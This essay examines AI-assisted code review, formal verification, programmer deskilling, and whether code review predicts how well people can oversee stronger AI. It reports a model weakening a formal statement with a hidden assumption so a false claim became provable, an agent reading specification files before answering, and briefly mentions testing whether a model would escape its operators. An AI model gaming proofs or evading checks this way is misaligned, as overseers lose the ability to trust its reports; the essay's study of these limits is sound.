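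According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude's proofs cover 239 entry points, the places where a fuzz test feeds data into a library. For each one, the compiled program exits normally on every input under 64 MB, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion. The guarantee applies to a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux.

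| Claim about a library | Does the proof establish it? |
|---|---|
| No input under 64 MB crashes the program at this entry point | Yes, if the model of the processor and of Linux is accurate |
| Larger inputs are safe | No |
| Functions that the fuzz test never calls are safe | No |
| The version compiled for another kind of processor is safe | No |
| The library gives correct answers | Only where an assertion in the program checks them |

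A proof of this kind would not have helped much in the gym experiment. The billing code that ignored refunds never crashed, so it could have had a valid proof and still incorrectly shown that members owed $50.

The guarantee is still valuable because attackers often exploit memory errors. It is also practical, since "never crash" is a sensible requirement for almost any program, and nobody had to ask the developers of 123 libraries what their software was for. OpenNET reports that when Claude went further and proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of the zlib compression format was correct, it had a published standard to use as the specification. Most software at most companies has no such standard.

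#### What lies outside the proof

A verified program still relies on software and hardware that the proof doesn't cover. *who watches the watchers* describes fuzzing a verified version of zlib written in Lean, a language for both programs and proofs. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) quotes the results. In 105 million runs, the verified application code had no memory errors of the kinds the fuzzer looked for. The fuzzing did find two bugs outside what the proofs covered, and one was a memory error in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that Lean programs need to run.

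This is a good result for the proofs, since the verified part held up. A reviewer can also use it to decide where to spend time. Verifying compiled code, as Claude did, removes the need to trust the compiler, because a faulty one can no longer undo the guarantee. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, gives the same reason for working on compiled programs and describes a proof that covers an entire program on x86, a much more widely used type of processor than RISC-V.

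### The specification problem

When a machine checks the proof, people mainly need to judge the specification, which states what has been proved about the code. The specification is usually much shorter than the code, but it can be wrong in ways that no proof checker will detect.

#### Proofs of the wrong thing

Suppose a function should return the largest number in a list, and its specification says only that the result must not be negative. A function that always returns 0 meets this specification, so a verifier will confirm that it is "correct", even though it returns 0 instead of 7 for the list [5, 3, 7]. This example comes from *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026), which examined what AI-written "verified" programs actually prove.

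Researchers reproduced an earlier system in which a model writes programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. On one set of simple tasks, the verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs. But 94.7% of the accepted programs included no formal condition that their result had to meet, so the verifier had confirmed only basic properties, such as that the program would eventually stop. Only 1.9% included a condition that referred to a separate specification.

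The figures don't show that the model was trying to avoid hard proofs. It followed the example in its instructions, which contained no promise about the result. As Vempaty and colleagues say, the mistake is using the verifier's acceptance rate to measure quality. Even so, a manager told that 99% of an agent's programs were "formally verified" would be badly misled.

They also tested their own system, which requires every program to refer to a specification. Between 11% and 15% of the resulting verified programs failed hidden tests. If the tests and tools were right, those programs met their specifications, but the specifications didn't describe what the task required.

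Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a company that sells formal verification, describe a subtler case. Researchers gave a model a deliberately false step, "3ˣ = 5, so 3ˣ⁺² = 51", and asked for a formal version. The right answer is 45, because 3ˣ⁺² is nine times 3ˣ. The model's version added the assumption that *x* is a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and in logic anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false statement became provable.

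A reviewer who compared the two versions would see the same equations in both and could easily overlook the addition. Tolmach and Klaus also point out that an agent rewarded for completing proofs has an incentive to weaken the statement instead of finding the bug. A proof checker won't catch this, because the proof of the weaker statement is valid. It therefore seems unwise to let the agent that writes the code make the final decision on its specification.

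The formal model of the program can be wrong too. When researchers asked Claude for a formal description of how Etcd, a data store, keeps its copies consistent, it returned essentially the textbook version of the method. The description passed every check but had little in common with Etcd's actual code, so a proof based on it would not have applied to Etcd.

#### Rules that nobody wrote down

In *The Specification as Quality Gate*, Zietsman (2026) tested how AI models review code without a specification. Each of three small experiments used five short functions with one planted bug apiece, and the models reviewed every function five times. For comparison, Zietsman wrote executable specifications, which are examples in nearly plain English that a computer can run against the code. One might require a ten-item list with five items per page to show items six to ten on the second page.

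The first experiment used textbook programming mistakes, such as a faulty rule for leap years. Claude caught all five bugs every time without a specification, because a capable model has already learned the rules that such mistakes break.

The bugs in the second experiment were errors only by the conventions of a particular industry. At first, descriptions inside the code stated those conventions, which unintentionally let Claude check the code against them. After Zietsman removed those hints, Claude still caught three of the bugs every time and a fourth in four reviews out of five. It never caught the last one, in a function that estimated interest rates by a different method from the one bond traders use. In all five reviews, it raised a different concern about the function and declared the calculation correct.

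The third experiment added models from other companies. The table shows how many of its five reviews of each function caught the bug:

| Rule that the code broke | Claude | GPT-5.4 | Gemini | Amazon Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel reserves for aircraft | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| When the "gas day" begins in energy trading | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Which medical codes can be the main diagnosis | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
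| Check digit in a ship's identification number | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Electricity billing | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The fuel rule requires a reserve of 30 minutes for jets and 45 for piston aircraft, but the code swapped the two numbers. In all five reviews, Claude stated the swapped numbers as the official rule. Under the medical rule, a code for the external cause of an injury, such as a fall, can't be a patient's main diagnosis. None of the 20 reviews caught the violation of this rule, so using a model from another company didn't help.

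The executable specifications caught every bug because Zietsman knew where the bugs were and wrote the specifications to expose them. Nobody can do that for a real bug they haven't found yet, so the comparison doesn't show that specifications find more bugs than AI reviewers in practice. It does show that a reviewer can read code competently and still have no way of knowing that it is wrong.

The samples are also tiny, as Zietsman acknowledges, with only 15 functions in all. Five reviews of one function by the same model add little information, because they mostly reflect the same knowledge and gaps. Amazon Q runs on a Claude model, so the four reviewers in the third experiment came from only three families. Small details also mattered a lot. Amazon Q caught the gas-day bug five times out of five until Zietsman deleted an unused line that hinted at the answer. In an early run, Gemini found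 the specification files and read them before answering, so Zietsman had to repeat that part without file access.

If anything, the problem is worse for companies than in these experiments. The aviation and medical rules are public, so a future model could learn them. The online shop's rule that no refund goes out before the warehouse confirms a return may exist only in three employees' memories. No reviewer, however capable, can check code against a rule it has never seen and can't infer.

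#### Can people judge specifications?

Having people review specifications instead of code helps only if they judge specifications better. *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, from the cryptographic software company Succinct, is mildly encouraging. Claude wrote the proofs with little human involvement, while people checked the formal theorems against the English versions. The work exposed a real error in 30 pages of dense mathematics. Writing the "trusted base", the definitions on which everything else depends, was harder than writing the proofs.

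These were specialists with a careful English text to compare against. Kaufman and colleagues asked programmers to judge short AI-written assertions, and the programmers caught only about half of the wrong ones, which is no better than reviewers do with code. An assertion about one example may be harder to judge than a general rule, because the reader has to work out the answer. But the "natural number" case suggests that reviewers can misjudge general rules too.

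The better argument for specifications is that people can reuse them. If agents make 100 changes to the shop's payment code, human reviewers have to look for a premature refund 100 times, and they may tire of it. If someone states the rule once in a form a computer can check, every later change has to satisfy it, so it makes sense for the team to spend an afternoon checking that the rule is right. The three employees who know the rule still have to write it down, and someone has to update it when the shop decides to refund loyal customers early.

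## Are programmers losing the skills that review needs?

Some programmers are probably losing these skills, but the evidence is much stronger for beginners than for experienced engineers. In a randomised trial, programmers who learned a new tool with AI understood it less well afterwards than those who learned it without AI. Other experiments show that people know somewhat less about code they produced with AI than about code they wrote themselves. Apparently nobody has tested whether experienced engineers get worse at finding flaws after years of handing their coding to agents, although many of them worry about it.

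People use the word "deskilling" for several different problems. Suppose three programmers work on the online shop. Ana joined last year and has always used an agent, so she never learned to trace a fault through a program. Ben could do this well in 2022 but has hardly done it since, and is now slow and unsure. Carla is as good at it as ever, but agents wrote most of last year's payment code, and she no longer knows where that code checks that a return has reached the warehouse. All three might approve the same faulty refund change.

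| Problem | Who is at risk | What a good test would compare |
|---|---|---|
| Skills never form (Ana) | Beginners, and anyone learning a new tool | Unaided work by people who learned with AI and people who learned without it |
| Skills fade, or atrophy (Ben) | Experienced engineers | The same engineers' unaided work before and after years of using AI |
| Knowledge of a codebase thins out (Carla) | Everyone who works on it | People's understanding of code they wrote and of code AI wrote for them |

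Each problem also needs a different remedy. Ana needs training, Ben needs practice, and Carla needs time with the payment code.

### Do beginners still learn?

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports the most direct experiment on whether programmers learn new skills while using AI. The researchers recruited 52 mostly junior software engineers who had used Python at least weekly for over a year. None of them knew Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once, such as waiting for replies from many servers. Participants had 35 minutes to build two features with Trio, and a randomly chosen group had an AI assistant that could write the correct code on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. They knew the quiz was coming, but the researchers had also encouraged them to work as fast as possible.

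The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for the group that coded by hand. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but a difference that small could be due to chance. The AI group saved so little time partly because several people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

The gap was widest on the debugging questions, the part of the quiz closest to review, since a reviewer has to notice that code is wrong and work out why. People without AI ran into more errors, including errors in their use of Trio. In its summary of the trial, Anthropic suggests that they probably learned to debug by fixing those errors, in which case an assistant that prevents the errors also removes the practice.

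Participants took the quiz minutes after the task, so the trial can't show whether the gap would last for months or close as people gained experience with Trio. But Anthropic sells a coding assistant, so it had little commercial reason to exaggerate the result.

#### How people used the assistant

The researchers watched screen recordings of the AI group and sorted participants by how they had worked:

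| Way of using AI | People | Average time | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, ended by delegating everything | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Relied on AI to debug and check the code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Had AI write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
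| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged about 33%. The 12 in the bottom three averaged about 69%, slightly more than the people who had no AI. AI seems to do little harm to learning when people use it to understand the code.

However, participants chose their own way of working. Stronger or more curious programmers may ask more conceptual questions, and people who lean on AI for debugging may do so because they are already struggling. The highest score in the table, 86%, comes from only two people. The table is a good source of ideas for a larger experiment, but it can't show that those who delegated would have scored better if they had asked for explanations.

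#### Longer courses and larger samples

Studies of students give a milder picture. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) combined ten earlier studies with 1,069 participants, all in schools or universities. It reports AI's effect as Hedges' g, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation. The standard deviation measures how widely individual scores vary. If it is 15 points on an exam, a g of 0.2 means a difference of three points.

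The overall effect on learning was 0.14, too small to distinguish from zero, but the result depended heavily on whether students could use AI in the exam. When they could, students who had AI throughout the course did much better than other students, with an effect of 0.76, or about 11 points on the exam in the example. When they couldn't, the two groups did about the same. The effect was −0.06, or about one point lower, with a plausible range from five points lower to four points higher.

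Shen and Tamkin's result, in a nearly identical unit, was about −0.74. Individual studies in the meta-analysis varied a lot, so one result that far from the average isn't a contradiction. The settings also differed, since a course lasts for weeks, with a teacher and time to catch up before the exam, whereas the trial took place in one sitting and rewarded speed. A junior engineer's job is long-term like the course but has the time pressure of the trial. Either result could be the better guide, and it would be wrong to say that AI generally stops people from learning to program.

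In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) studied how 10,419 users practiced on Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Yao couldn't observe who used AI, so the study looked for habits that AI use would probably produce: solving more problems at the first attempt, needing fewer attempts per solved problem, and making fewer quick retries after a failure.

After the release of ChatGPT, users who showed this pattern one standard deviation more strongly gained about 18 fewer rating points, roughly 6% of the average gain. The pattern had no clear link to rating gains among users who had also reached either of two elite competitions that ban AI. Among recent entrants to one of these, the International Collegiate Programming Contest, those who had moved further towards the pattern tended to be on higher-scoring teams, though the evidence is borderline.

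Yao's explanation is that some people use AI to avoid practice while others use it to practise better, and that supervised qualifying rounds filter out the first group. This fits what Shen and Tamkin found, but the evidence is indirect. Solving a problem at the first attempt can also be a sign of talent, and the change in habits doesn't clearly coincide with the release of any AI tool. Codeforces contests are unsupervised, so some ratings may also reflect help from AI. If the 6% does reflect lost practice, the loss is small.

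#### Who is ready to review?

Senior engineers can no longer tell as easily which beginners have learned well, even if most have. For *Mentorship, Interrupted*, Xing, Feng and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 mentors and organisers from Google Summer of Code, which pairs newcomers with open-source projects. Some newcomers later return as mentors, so the programme helps supply the projects' future reviewers.

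Mentors used to judge what newcomers understood by reading their code. One mentor described choosing an applicant with a sound proposal, then discovering they couldn't use Git, the standard tool for recording changes to code. Another asked contributors why they had made a change and got an AI-generated answer. Mentors responded by interviewing applicants and checking work more closely, which left less time for teaching. One organisation left the programme because it couldn't keep up with the work.

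Xing and colleagues didn't interview any newcomers, so their study can't show that newcomers learn less than before. But a working pull request used to be reasonable evidence that its author could judge other people's code, and mentors no longer trust that evidence.

### Do experienced engineers lose their skills?

#### Bainbridge's argument

The worry that experienced people will lose their skills is much older than AI coding. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge wrote that designers automate industrial plants because they think machines are more reliable than people. They then leave people the jobs they couldn't automate, mostly watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

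Bainbridge argued that operators who only monitor an automated plant get worse at running it, because skills fade without use. Their knowledge suffers too, since people recall most easily what they use often, and they learn which actions work by trying them and seeing the results. Yet the machine tends to fail in unusual situations, when operators need more skill than they do in normal operation.

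The decline in skill can stay hidden for a generation. The first people to supervise an automated plant once ran it by hand and still draw on that experience, but their successors lack it. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

Watching is also hard in itself, because people can't pay close attention for long to a display where almost nothing happens. And if a computer makes decisions because it can weigh more information faster than a person, the person can't check them as they happen.

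Much of this applies to code review. Today's senior reviewers learned by writing code, and many of their successors will have written far less of it. But a plant operator may have only minutes to act, while a reviewer can usually take a day and ask for help. Reviewers also read code all day, which is closer to practice than watching a dial. Bainbridge's argument gives good reason to expect programmers to lose some skill, but it can't be used to estimate how much.

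#### What engineers at Anthropic say

*How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) covers the company's own staff, who had adopted AI coding earlier and more fully than most. In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. On average, they said they used Claude in 59% of their work. More than half said they could "fully delegate" no more than 20% of their work, so most of that use still needed supervision.

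Several employees feared losing the ability to supervise Claude. The report calls this the "paradox of supervision", because using Claude well requires supervision, and supervising it requires coding skills that may fade when people rely on it too much. One employee worried more about losing the ability to supervise Claude than about losing the ability to code alone.

Another engineer explained how the loss might happen. An engineer who tracks down a hard bug by hand reads a lot of code and documentation unrelated to the bug, and learns how the system works along the way. Claude goes straight to the problem, so the engineer learns much less. A senior engineer mostly used AI where the right answer was already familiar, and credited that familiarity to years of doing the work "the hard way". This engineer would worry more if they were earlier in their career, which is Bainbridge's point about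 successors.

Others disagreed. One said that AI still made them think problems through and had sped up their learning in some areas. Another had lost only less important skills, such as making charts.

The study recorded what well-placed people believed but didn't test their skills. The answers weren't anonymous, and everyone worked for the company that makes the tool, although this might have discouraged complaints more than encouraged them. The interviewees were the first 53 people to respond, who may have had unusually strong opinions. The staff were using Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, and engineers can delegate much more to current models.

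#### Less practice

Skills atrophy only when people stop practicing them, so it helps to know what engineers have stopped doing. *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (Mali, Leinonen and Edwards, 2026) asked 48 programmers to rate 26 statements about their work from 1 to 5, once for programming with AI and once for programming without it.

| Statement | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
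| I search documentation or forums | 4.19 | 2.46 |
| I step through code with a debugger | 3.92 | 2.69 |
| I control the code's design and architecture | 4.54 | 3.38 |
| I review other developers' pull requests | 3.92 | 3.25 |
| I find and fix bugs | 4.15 | 4.04 |

Bug-fixing barely changed, but stepping through a program to see why it fails became much less common. The ratings fell more among people with at least five years' experience, who have the most skill to lose. But these were a few volunteers describing their own habits, and people don't always get worse at something they do less often.

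Records of actual work also support this. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (Xu and Poonacha K., 2025) found that the core developers of open-source projects reviewed 6.5% more code after GitHub Copilot arrived, while their output of original code fell 19%. For *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, Vella and Blincoe (2026) surveyed professional engineers twice, six months apart, and the engineers also described a modest shift from writing code to checking it.

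#### The missing measurement

No published study seems to have given experienced engineers the same kind of test, without AI, before and after a long period of using it. Maier and colleagues list deskilling among experienced developers as a subject for future long-term studies. The claim that senior engineers are losing their ability to review therefore rests on a sound general argument, evidence that they practice less, and their own impressions.

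The nearest measurement of this kind of skill loss comes from medicine, in a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues that Yao cites. Four centres in Poland introduced an AI system that points out possible adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer, during colonoscopies. In the three months before, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without AI.

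The comparison covered 795 procedures before and 648 after, enough to make chance an unlikely explanation. The doctors were experienced, and their work was somewhat like a code reviewer's, since both jobs involve searching through mostly normal material for occasional problems that are easy to miss.

But it was an observational study, with no comparison group of centres without AI. Critics pointed out that the number of procedures nearly doubled after the AI arrived, so the doctors may have been busier or more tired. The patients may also have differed, and because nobody knew how many of them had adenomas, the detection rate doesn't show what share of those cases the doctors caught. Three months also seems a short time for doctors to lose a skill they had built over thousands of procedures. Perhaps they had come to expect the AI's prompts and looked less carefully without them. That would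 still be bad for patients, but inattention should be easier to correct than a lost skill.

A study of patent lawyers found the opposite pattern. Yao describes a three-month experiment by Autor and colleagues in which some practising lawyers drafted with AI. In a later task without AI, the senior lawyers who had used it outperformed those who hadn't. Junior lawyers who had used it showed no average gain, but more of them scored either well or poorly. Using AI for a few months evidently doesn't always weaken experienced people's skills, and in some kinds of work they may learn from it.

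### Do people know their own code less well?

Researchers have measured this directly, and the effect looks real but moderate, at least in the first hours after people produce the code. In *More Code, Less Understanding?*, Martin-Lopez, Tufano and colleagues (2026) gave 69 people (47 students, 14 professional developers and eight researchers) two programming tasks each, one with AI and one without. After each task, participants answered questions about their own program, such as where in the code a certain behaviour was implemented. An OpenAI model wrote the questions, and participants could look at the code while they answered.

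The median participant answered all the questions correctly without AI and 87.5% of them with it. After adjusting for other differences, the researchers estimated that AI lowered the chance of a correct answer by about six percentage points. They call this a loss of "code ownership", meaning the ability to explain and answer for one's code.

The participants also got far more done with AI. Their median completeness score was 84 out of 100, compared with 35 without it. Someone who can explain most of a nearly finished program may know more in total than someone who can explain all of a program that is only about a third done. But what matters to a reviewer is the part that nobody can explain.

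The loss was greatest on the task where AI helped most, which was writing a set of tests. Master's students answered an average of 55% of questions correctly with AI and 93% without. Only 12 students did this task, so the numbers are rough, but poor understanding of tests would be especially unfortunate because reviewers use tests to judge the rest of the code.

Among the professionals and researchers alone, the estimated effect was about the same size as in the whole sample. But that group had only 22 people, and the estimate was so uncertain that AI could have greatly reduced their understanding or slightly improved it. The experiment therefore can't settle whether experience protects people from losing understanding when they use AI.

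#### Authors, requesters and strangers

*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) reports a smaller experiment in which 35 students, academics and developers wrote one short piece of code by hand and another with an AI chatbot. The researchers then secretly planted errors in both pieces, and in a third that the participants had never seen, and asked the participants to find them.

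| | Code they wrote by hand | Code they wrote with AI | Code they had never seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Average time per error found | 37 seconds | 60 seconds | 109 seconds |
| Share of reported errors that were wrong | 2.4% | 3.4% | 12.7% |

So someone who asks an AI for code understands it better than a stranger would, but less well than if they had written it themselves. Participants said they simply remembered the original code for 59% of the errors they found in their own work and 34% of those they found in the AI-assisted work. People who relied heavily on the chatbot and engaged little with the task did worse than the others.

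In ordinary review, the reviewer is unfamiliar with the code. When an agent wrote the code, the person who knows the most about it may be the developer who requested it, who is often also the only person to review it.

On these small tasks, AI saved participants about ten minutes of programming but added about 30 seconds when they searched for errors. A team loses that extra time again whenever someone needs to understand the code, though, and several participants expected the gap to grow with the size of the program. But people also forget code they wrote themselves, so the advantage of having written it may shrink over the months.

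About half of the participants who rated their understanding gave their AI-assisted code the same rating as their handwritten code. However, programmers in Mali and colleagues' survey reported that in everyday work they were more likely to lose track of what code was supposed to do when they used AI. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), students who used ChatGPT considered 45% of the code they submitted their own, compared with 81% for students who worked without AI. These percentages measure students' sense of ownership rather than their knowledge, but people may be less willing to take responsibility for code that doesn't feel like theirs.

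#### Can someone else take over the code?

AI-assisted code may be no harder to follow than other code. In *Echoes of AI*, by Borg and colleagues (2025), some developers added a feature to an existing program, with or without AI, and other developers then extended the result without AI. The experiment involved 151 people and found no consistent sign that AI-assisted code was harder to maintain, according to Martin-Lopez and colleagues. Programmers' loss of knowledge seems to come from spending less time working on the code, and they could make up for it by reading the code later.

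AI can help with that reading. At Anthropic, 42% of the staff surveyed used Claude every day to understand existing code. An engineer who can get a correct answer in seconds about where the shop checks for returned goods has less need to remember it. But engineers have to know enough to ask. Carla would ask about returns because she once knew the rule, while a newcomer might never think to ask.

### Would losing these skills matter?

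Some engineers accept that their skills are fading and aren't troubled by it. One at Anthropic said their skills were "for sure atrophying" but could return if needed.

#### Programming has become more abstract before

Early programmers wrote instructions for a particular machine and managed its memory by hand. Compilers, programs that translate more readable languages into machine instructions, took over most of that work. Few programmers today could check a compiler's output, and hardly anyone thinks they should. Some argue from this history that English is the next programming language, and that reading code will become as rare as reading machine instructions.

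The comparison with compilers is only partly convincing. A compiler follows fixed rules, and its many users would soon notice if it routinely broke them. An agent has to interpret requests that may be ambiguous. For example, if customers can cancel "within an hour of placing an order" and a payment goes through 20 minutes late, the agent must decide when the hour starts. Someone then has to look at the code or its behaviour to find out what the agent decided.

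The analogy with compilers gets stronger as independent checks improve. If a machine can prove that code meets its specification, people can ignore the code much as they ignore a compiler's output. They would then need to be good at writing and judging specifications, and it is unclear how well people can learn that without ever having programmed. One engineer at Anthropic also noted that earlier abstractions caused most programmers to lose a deep understanding of how memory works.

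#### Skills may come back

People usually relearn a skill faster than they learned it, so Ben may need only a few weeks of practice. This helps an engineer who knows that a difficult manual job is coming. It helps a reviewer less, because a silent defect gives no warning that the old skill is needed. Confidence was a poor guide in the gym experiment, so reviewers may not notice that their skills have declined. Faster relearning also doesn't help Ana, who has no earlier skill to recover.

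#### Reviewing may be practice

Engineers now spend more time reviewing code, which gives them practice in some of the skills that review requires. Participants in the gym experiment did better in the second round, perhaps partly because of practice.

Rajpal (2026) argues in *From Producing to Validating* that checking a machine's work weakens skills. The example is translation, where many professionals went from translating texts to correcting machine drafts, often for less money. Writers who make the same switch lose the practice that once improved their writing, because they spend those hours correcting a machine's mistakes. This is a position paper without measurements, and it focuses mainly on freelancers, who lack the training and colleagues that employees have.

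Bainbridge's account suggests that the answer may depend on feedback, because people learn from an action when they see whether it worked. A programmer who writes faulty code usually finds out when it fails, often within minutes, but a reviewer who approves it may never find out. Reviewing probably keeps people good at reading code, but it may do little to improve their judgement about what to look for unless someone tells them what they missed. Researchers have yet to compare engineers who only review code with engineers who also write it.

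#### AI can teach

Tools that let people avoid learning can also help them learn faster. Yao describes an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in high-school mathematics. Access to an ordinary ChatGPT interface raised students' grades on practice problems by 48% but lowered their grades on exams taken without AI by 17%. A version designed to give hints raised practice grades without lowering exam grades. Yao also cites research in which training with chess computers raised players' ratings by about 11 points a year, with most of the gains among weaker players.

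Chess players improve by using computers partly because they can't use them in competition and still have to choose their own moves. A programmer under a deadline can let AI write the code. AI could make Ana a better programmer than she would have become alone, but only if her employer gave her time to ask it questions and she wanted the answers as well as the code.

#### The old way of working may not return

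Another engineer at Anthropic rejected the idea of "getting rusty" altogether, because it assumes that coding will go back to how it was before AI. That is a fair objection to judging programmers by how well they work alone. If an engineer will always have AI, it makes more sense to measure how many flaws the engineer and the AI find together. Many old skills, such as remembering the exact name of a function, hardly help with that.

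Engineers can less easily give up debugging and understanding a system, because they need these skills to tell when the AI is wrong. Someone who can't investigate an AI reviewer's comment has to guess whether it is right. In the gym experiment, the more proficient programmers fixed more of the silent defects, even though everyone had the same agent to ask.

How much the loss matters therefore depends on what a team still expects from its reviewers. If tests and proofs cover the refund rules, Ben can forget how to write refund code and customers may never notice. But if the shop relies on him to catch what the tests and AI reviewers miss, he needs to be better at finding flaws than he was in 2022, because the ones that reach him will be harder to spot.

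## Where does code review differ from supervising stronger AI?

Code review is probably easier than supervising stronger AI, because people can run code and undo most mistakes. But ordinary reviewers take less care than safety auditors could, so their failures don't show that a serious audit would fail. The evidence better supports the narrower conclusion that supervision weakens, even in code, wherever nobody has said precisely what a correct answer would be.

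### Why code might be the easy case

Suppose an AI company asks an AI system whether its next model is safe to release. The system returns a long report concluding that a new training method has made the model honest. The company's auditors have to decide whether to believe it.

A programmer who reviews the online shop's refund code has several advantages over these auditors. The programmer can run the code, see whether the customer gets $50 back, and repeat the test after every later change. If a mistake gets through, the shop can restore the old version and repay its customers. Many people know how to program, so the shop can ask for a second opinion. The auditors can't test a conclusion by running it, and if the report is wrong, they may learn this only from the harm it causes.

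If people with the programmer's advantages still miss about half of the flaws, people without them should miss more. That is the easy-case argument.

The ability to undo mistakes may be the most important of these advantages. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a researcher's note to colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute, compares research that makes AI more capable with alignment research, which tries to make AI do what people intend. The note warns that alignment research may lack tasks where researchers can safely learn from outcomes. For example, to learn for certain whether a powerful model would escape its operators' control, researchers would have to give it a real chance to escape.

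Expertise matters too. In *Aligned to whom?*, the software engineer Lopopolo (2026) reports never having been happy with the code that models write by default. Seeing those faults makes Lopopolo reluctant to trust the same models in accounting or law, where only a specialist would notice similar faults. This suggests that people may trust AI most in the fields they know least about, though it is one engineer's experience.

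But the easy-case argument assumes that reviewers use their advantages. Participants in the gym experiment could run the code as many times as they liked, but they often didn't think of the right case to test. An auditor may find it no harder to think of the right question. Small mistakes also matter more in code than in most writing. One wrong character made the back-to-back classes overlap, but a typo rarely changes the conclusion of a report.

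### Why ordinary review might be a poor test

People who review code at work usually have other things to do, and their employers want the changes merged. Companies accept some bugs because fixing them later costs less than finding them all beforehand. Reviewers also tend to assume the author was trying to do the job properly. Auditors of a dangerous model could have weeks to work, a team of specialists and instructions to assume something is wrong. On this view, the low catch rates mostly reflect what companies are willing to pay for.

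The evidence supports some premises of the two arguments much better than others:

| Premise | Evidence from code review | How well supported |
|---|---|---|
| People can test code | With official test results, all six AI reviewers in one experiment caught at least 90% of defective patches | Well, where someone has written the right test |
| Teams can undo most changes | The Claude Code team reverses some merged changes | Well for mistakes that someone notices, but a leaked password stays leaked |
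| Many people can judge code | People already familiar with the code do most reviews | Poorly, since few people know any one codebase |
| Commercial pressure weakens review | At a company that doubled its output per engineer, the share of changes with human review fell from 89% to 68% | Fairly well, but from few companies |
| Companies tolerate bugs | OpenAI let its AI reviewer miss some flaws to avoid false alarms | Well |
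| A careful audit would catch far more | None that tests it directly | Unknown |

The case against learning from ordinary review depends heavily on the last row. In the experiments, removing commercial pressure was not enough to make review reliable. The professionals Tufano and colleagues studied had no product to ship, but they found only half of the planted issues. However, they had little at stake, and nobody has published a comparable test of specialists who work together for weeks.

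How much a larger team would help depends on why people miss flaws. If five auditors each catch half of the flaws and their misses are independent, together they miss only about 3% (0.5⁵). But if 30% of the flaws break a rule that none of the five knows, the team will miss at least 30%, even if each auditor still catches half of all the flaws by finding most of the others.

*Can we safely automate alignment research?* argues that people have a good record of evaluating ordinary science but a weaker one with conceptual work, such as arguments about how a future AI would behave. A safety audit would probably involve both. It might face commercial pressure too, since a company waiting to release a model has good reason to want the audit finished.

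### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, distinguishes crisp tasks from fuzzy ones. A task is crisp if people can clearly check the result, as in a programming contest, where organisers run every entry against known answers. It is fuzzy if there are no clear criteria for success. Leike says most alignment research is "not very crisp" and that evaluating it takes research taste.

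Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, add that human judgement of fuzzy tasks is systematically flawed. This makes the problem worse, because asking more people reduces random errors but not errors they share.

Ordinary programming includes both crisp tasks, such as "refund $50 for a cancelled $50 order", and fuzzy ones, such as "make cancelling easy for customers". The easy-case argument is most convincing for the crisp tasks, where reviewers can get a definite answer if they think to ask for it.

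Leike wrote in *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026) that Anthropic had made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, although its scalable oversight research had focused on them for much of 2025. He didn't think this would necessarily prevent AI from doing alignment research, because researchers had found ways to measure progress in many parts of it.

One of these is weak-to-strong generalisation. Researchers train a strong model on answers from a weaker model, which stands in for a human supervisor who makes mistakes. They then calculate how much of the gap between the two models the training closed:

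performance gap recovered = (trained model's score − weak model's score) / (strong model's best score − weak model's score).

Suppose the weak model scores 60%, and the strong model would score 90% if it trained on correct answers. If the strong model scores 80% after training on the weak model's answers instead, it has recovered 20 points of the 30-point gap, or 67%.

Leike also described current alignment work as being on "easy mode", because people can still read and understand what models produce. In Leike's plan, people only need to build an AI that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they trust to align a superintelligence. They could supervise this AI because they would understand its work.

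The experiments on code give some reason to doubt that last step. Participants in the gym experiment could read every line of very short functions but missed most of the silent defects. Models have also become much stronger since January, so "easy mode" may not last long.

### Can good results show that research code is sound?

Even a well-defined measurement depends on the code that calculates it, and AI now writes most of that code. Some people who work on AI safety argue that researchers can't tell from good results that this code is trustworthy, so they have to understand it too.

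Researchers run an experiment because they don't know the answer, so they can't check its code against an answer key the way contest judges can, even if the code looks like a contest entry. Whether the code measures what they meant to measure depends on many small decisions that no specification fully covers.

For example, an AI might write the scoring program for the weak-to-strong experiment above. Out of 100 questions, the trained model gets 64 right, gets 16 wrong and leaves 20 blank. The researchers meant blanks to count as wrong, which would give a score of 64%, but the program divides by the 80 questions the model answered and reports 80%. The method therefore seems to have recovered 20 of the 30 points in the gap, or 67%, when it recovered only 4, or 13%. The program runs without errors, and its tests pass because none of them includes a blank.

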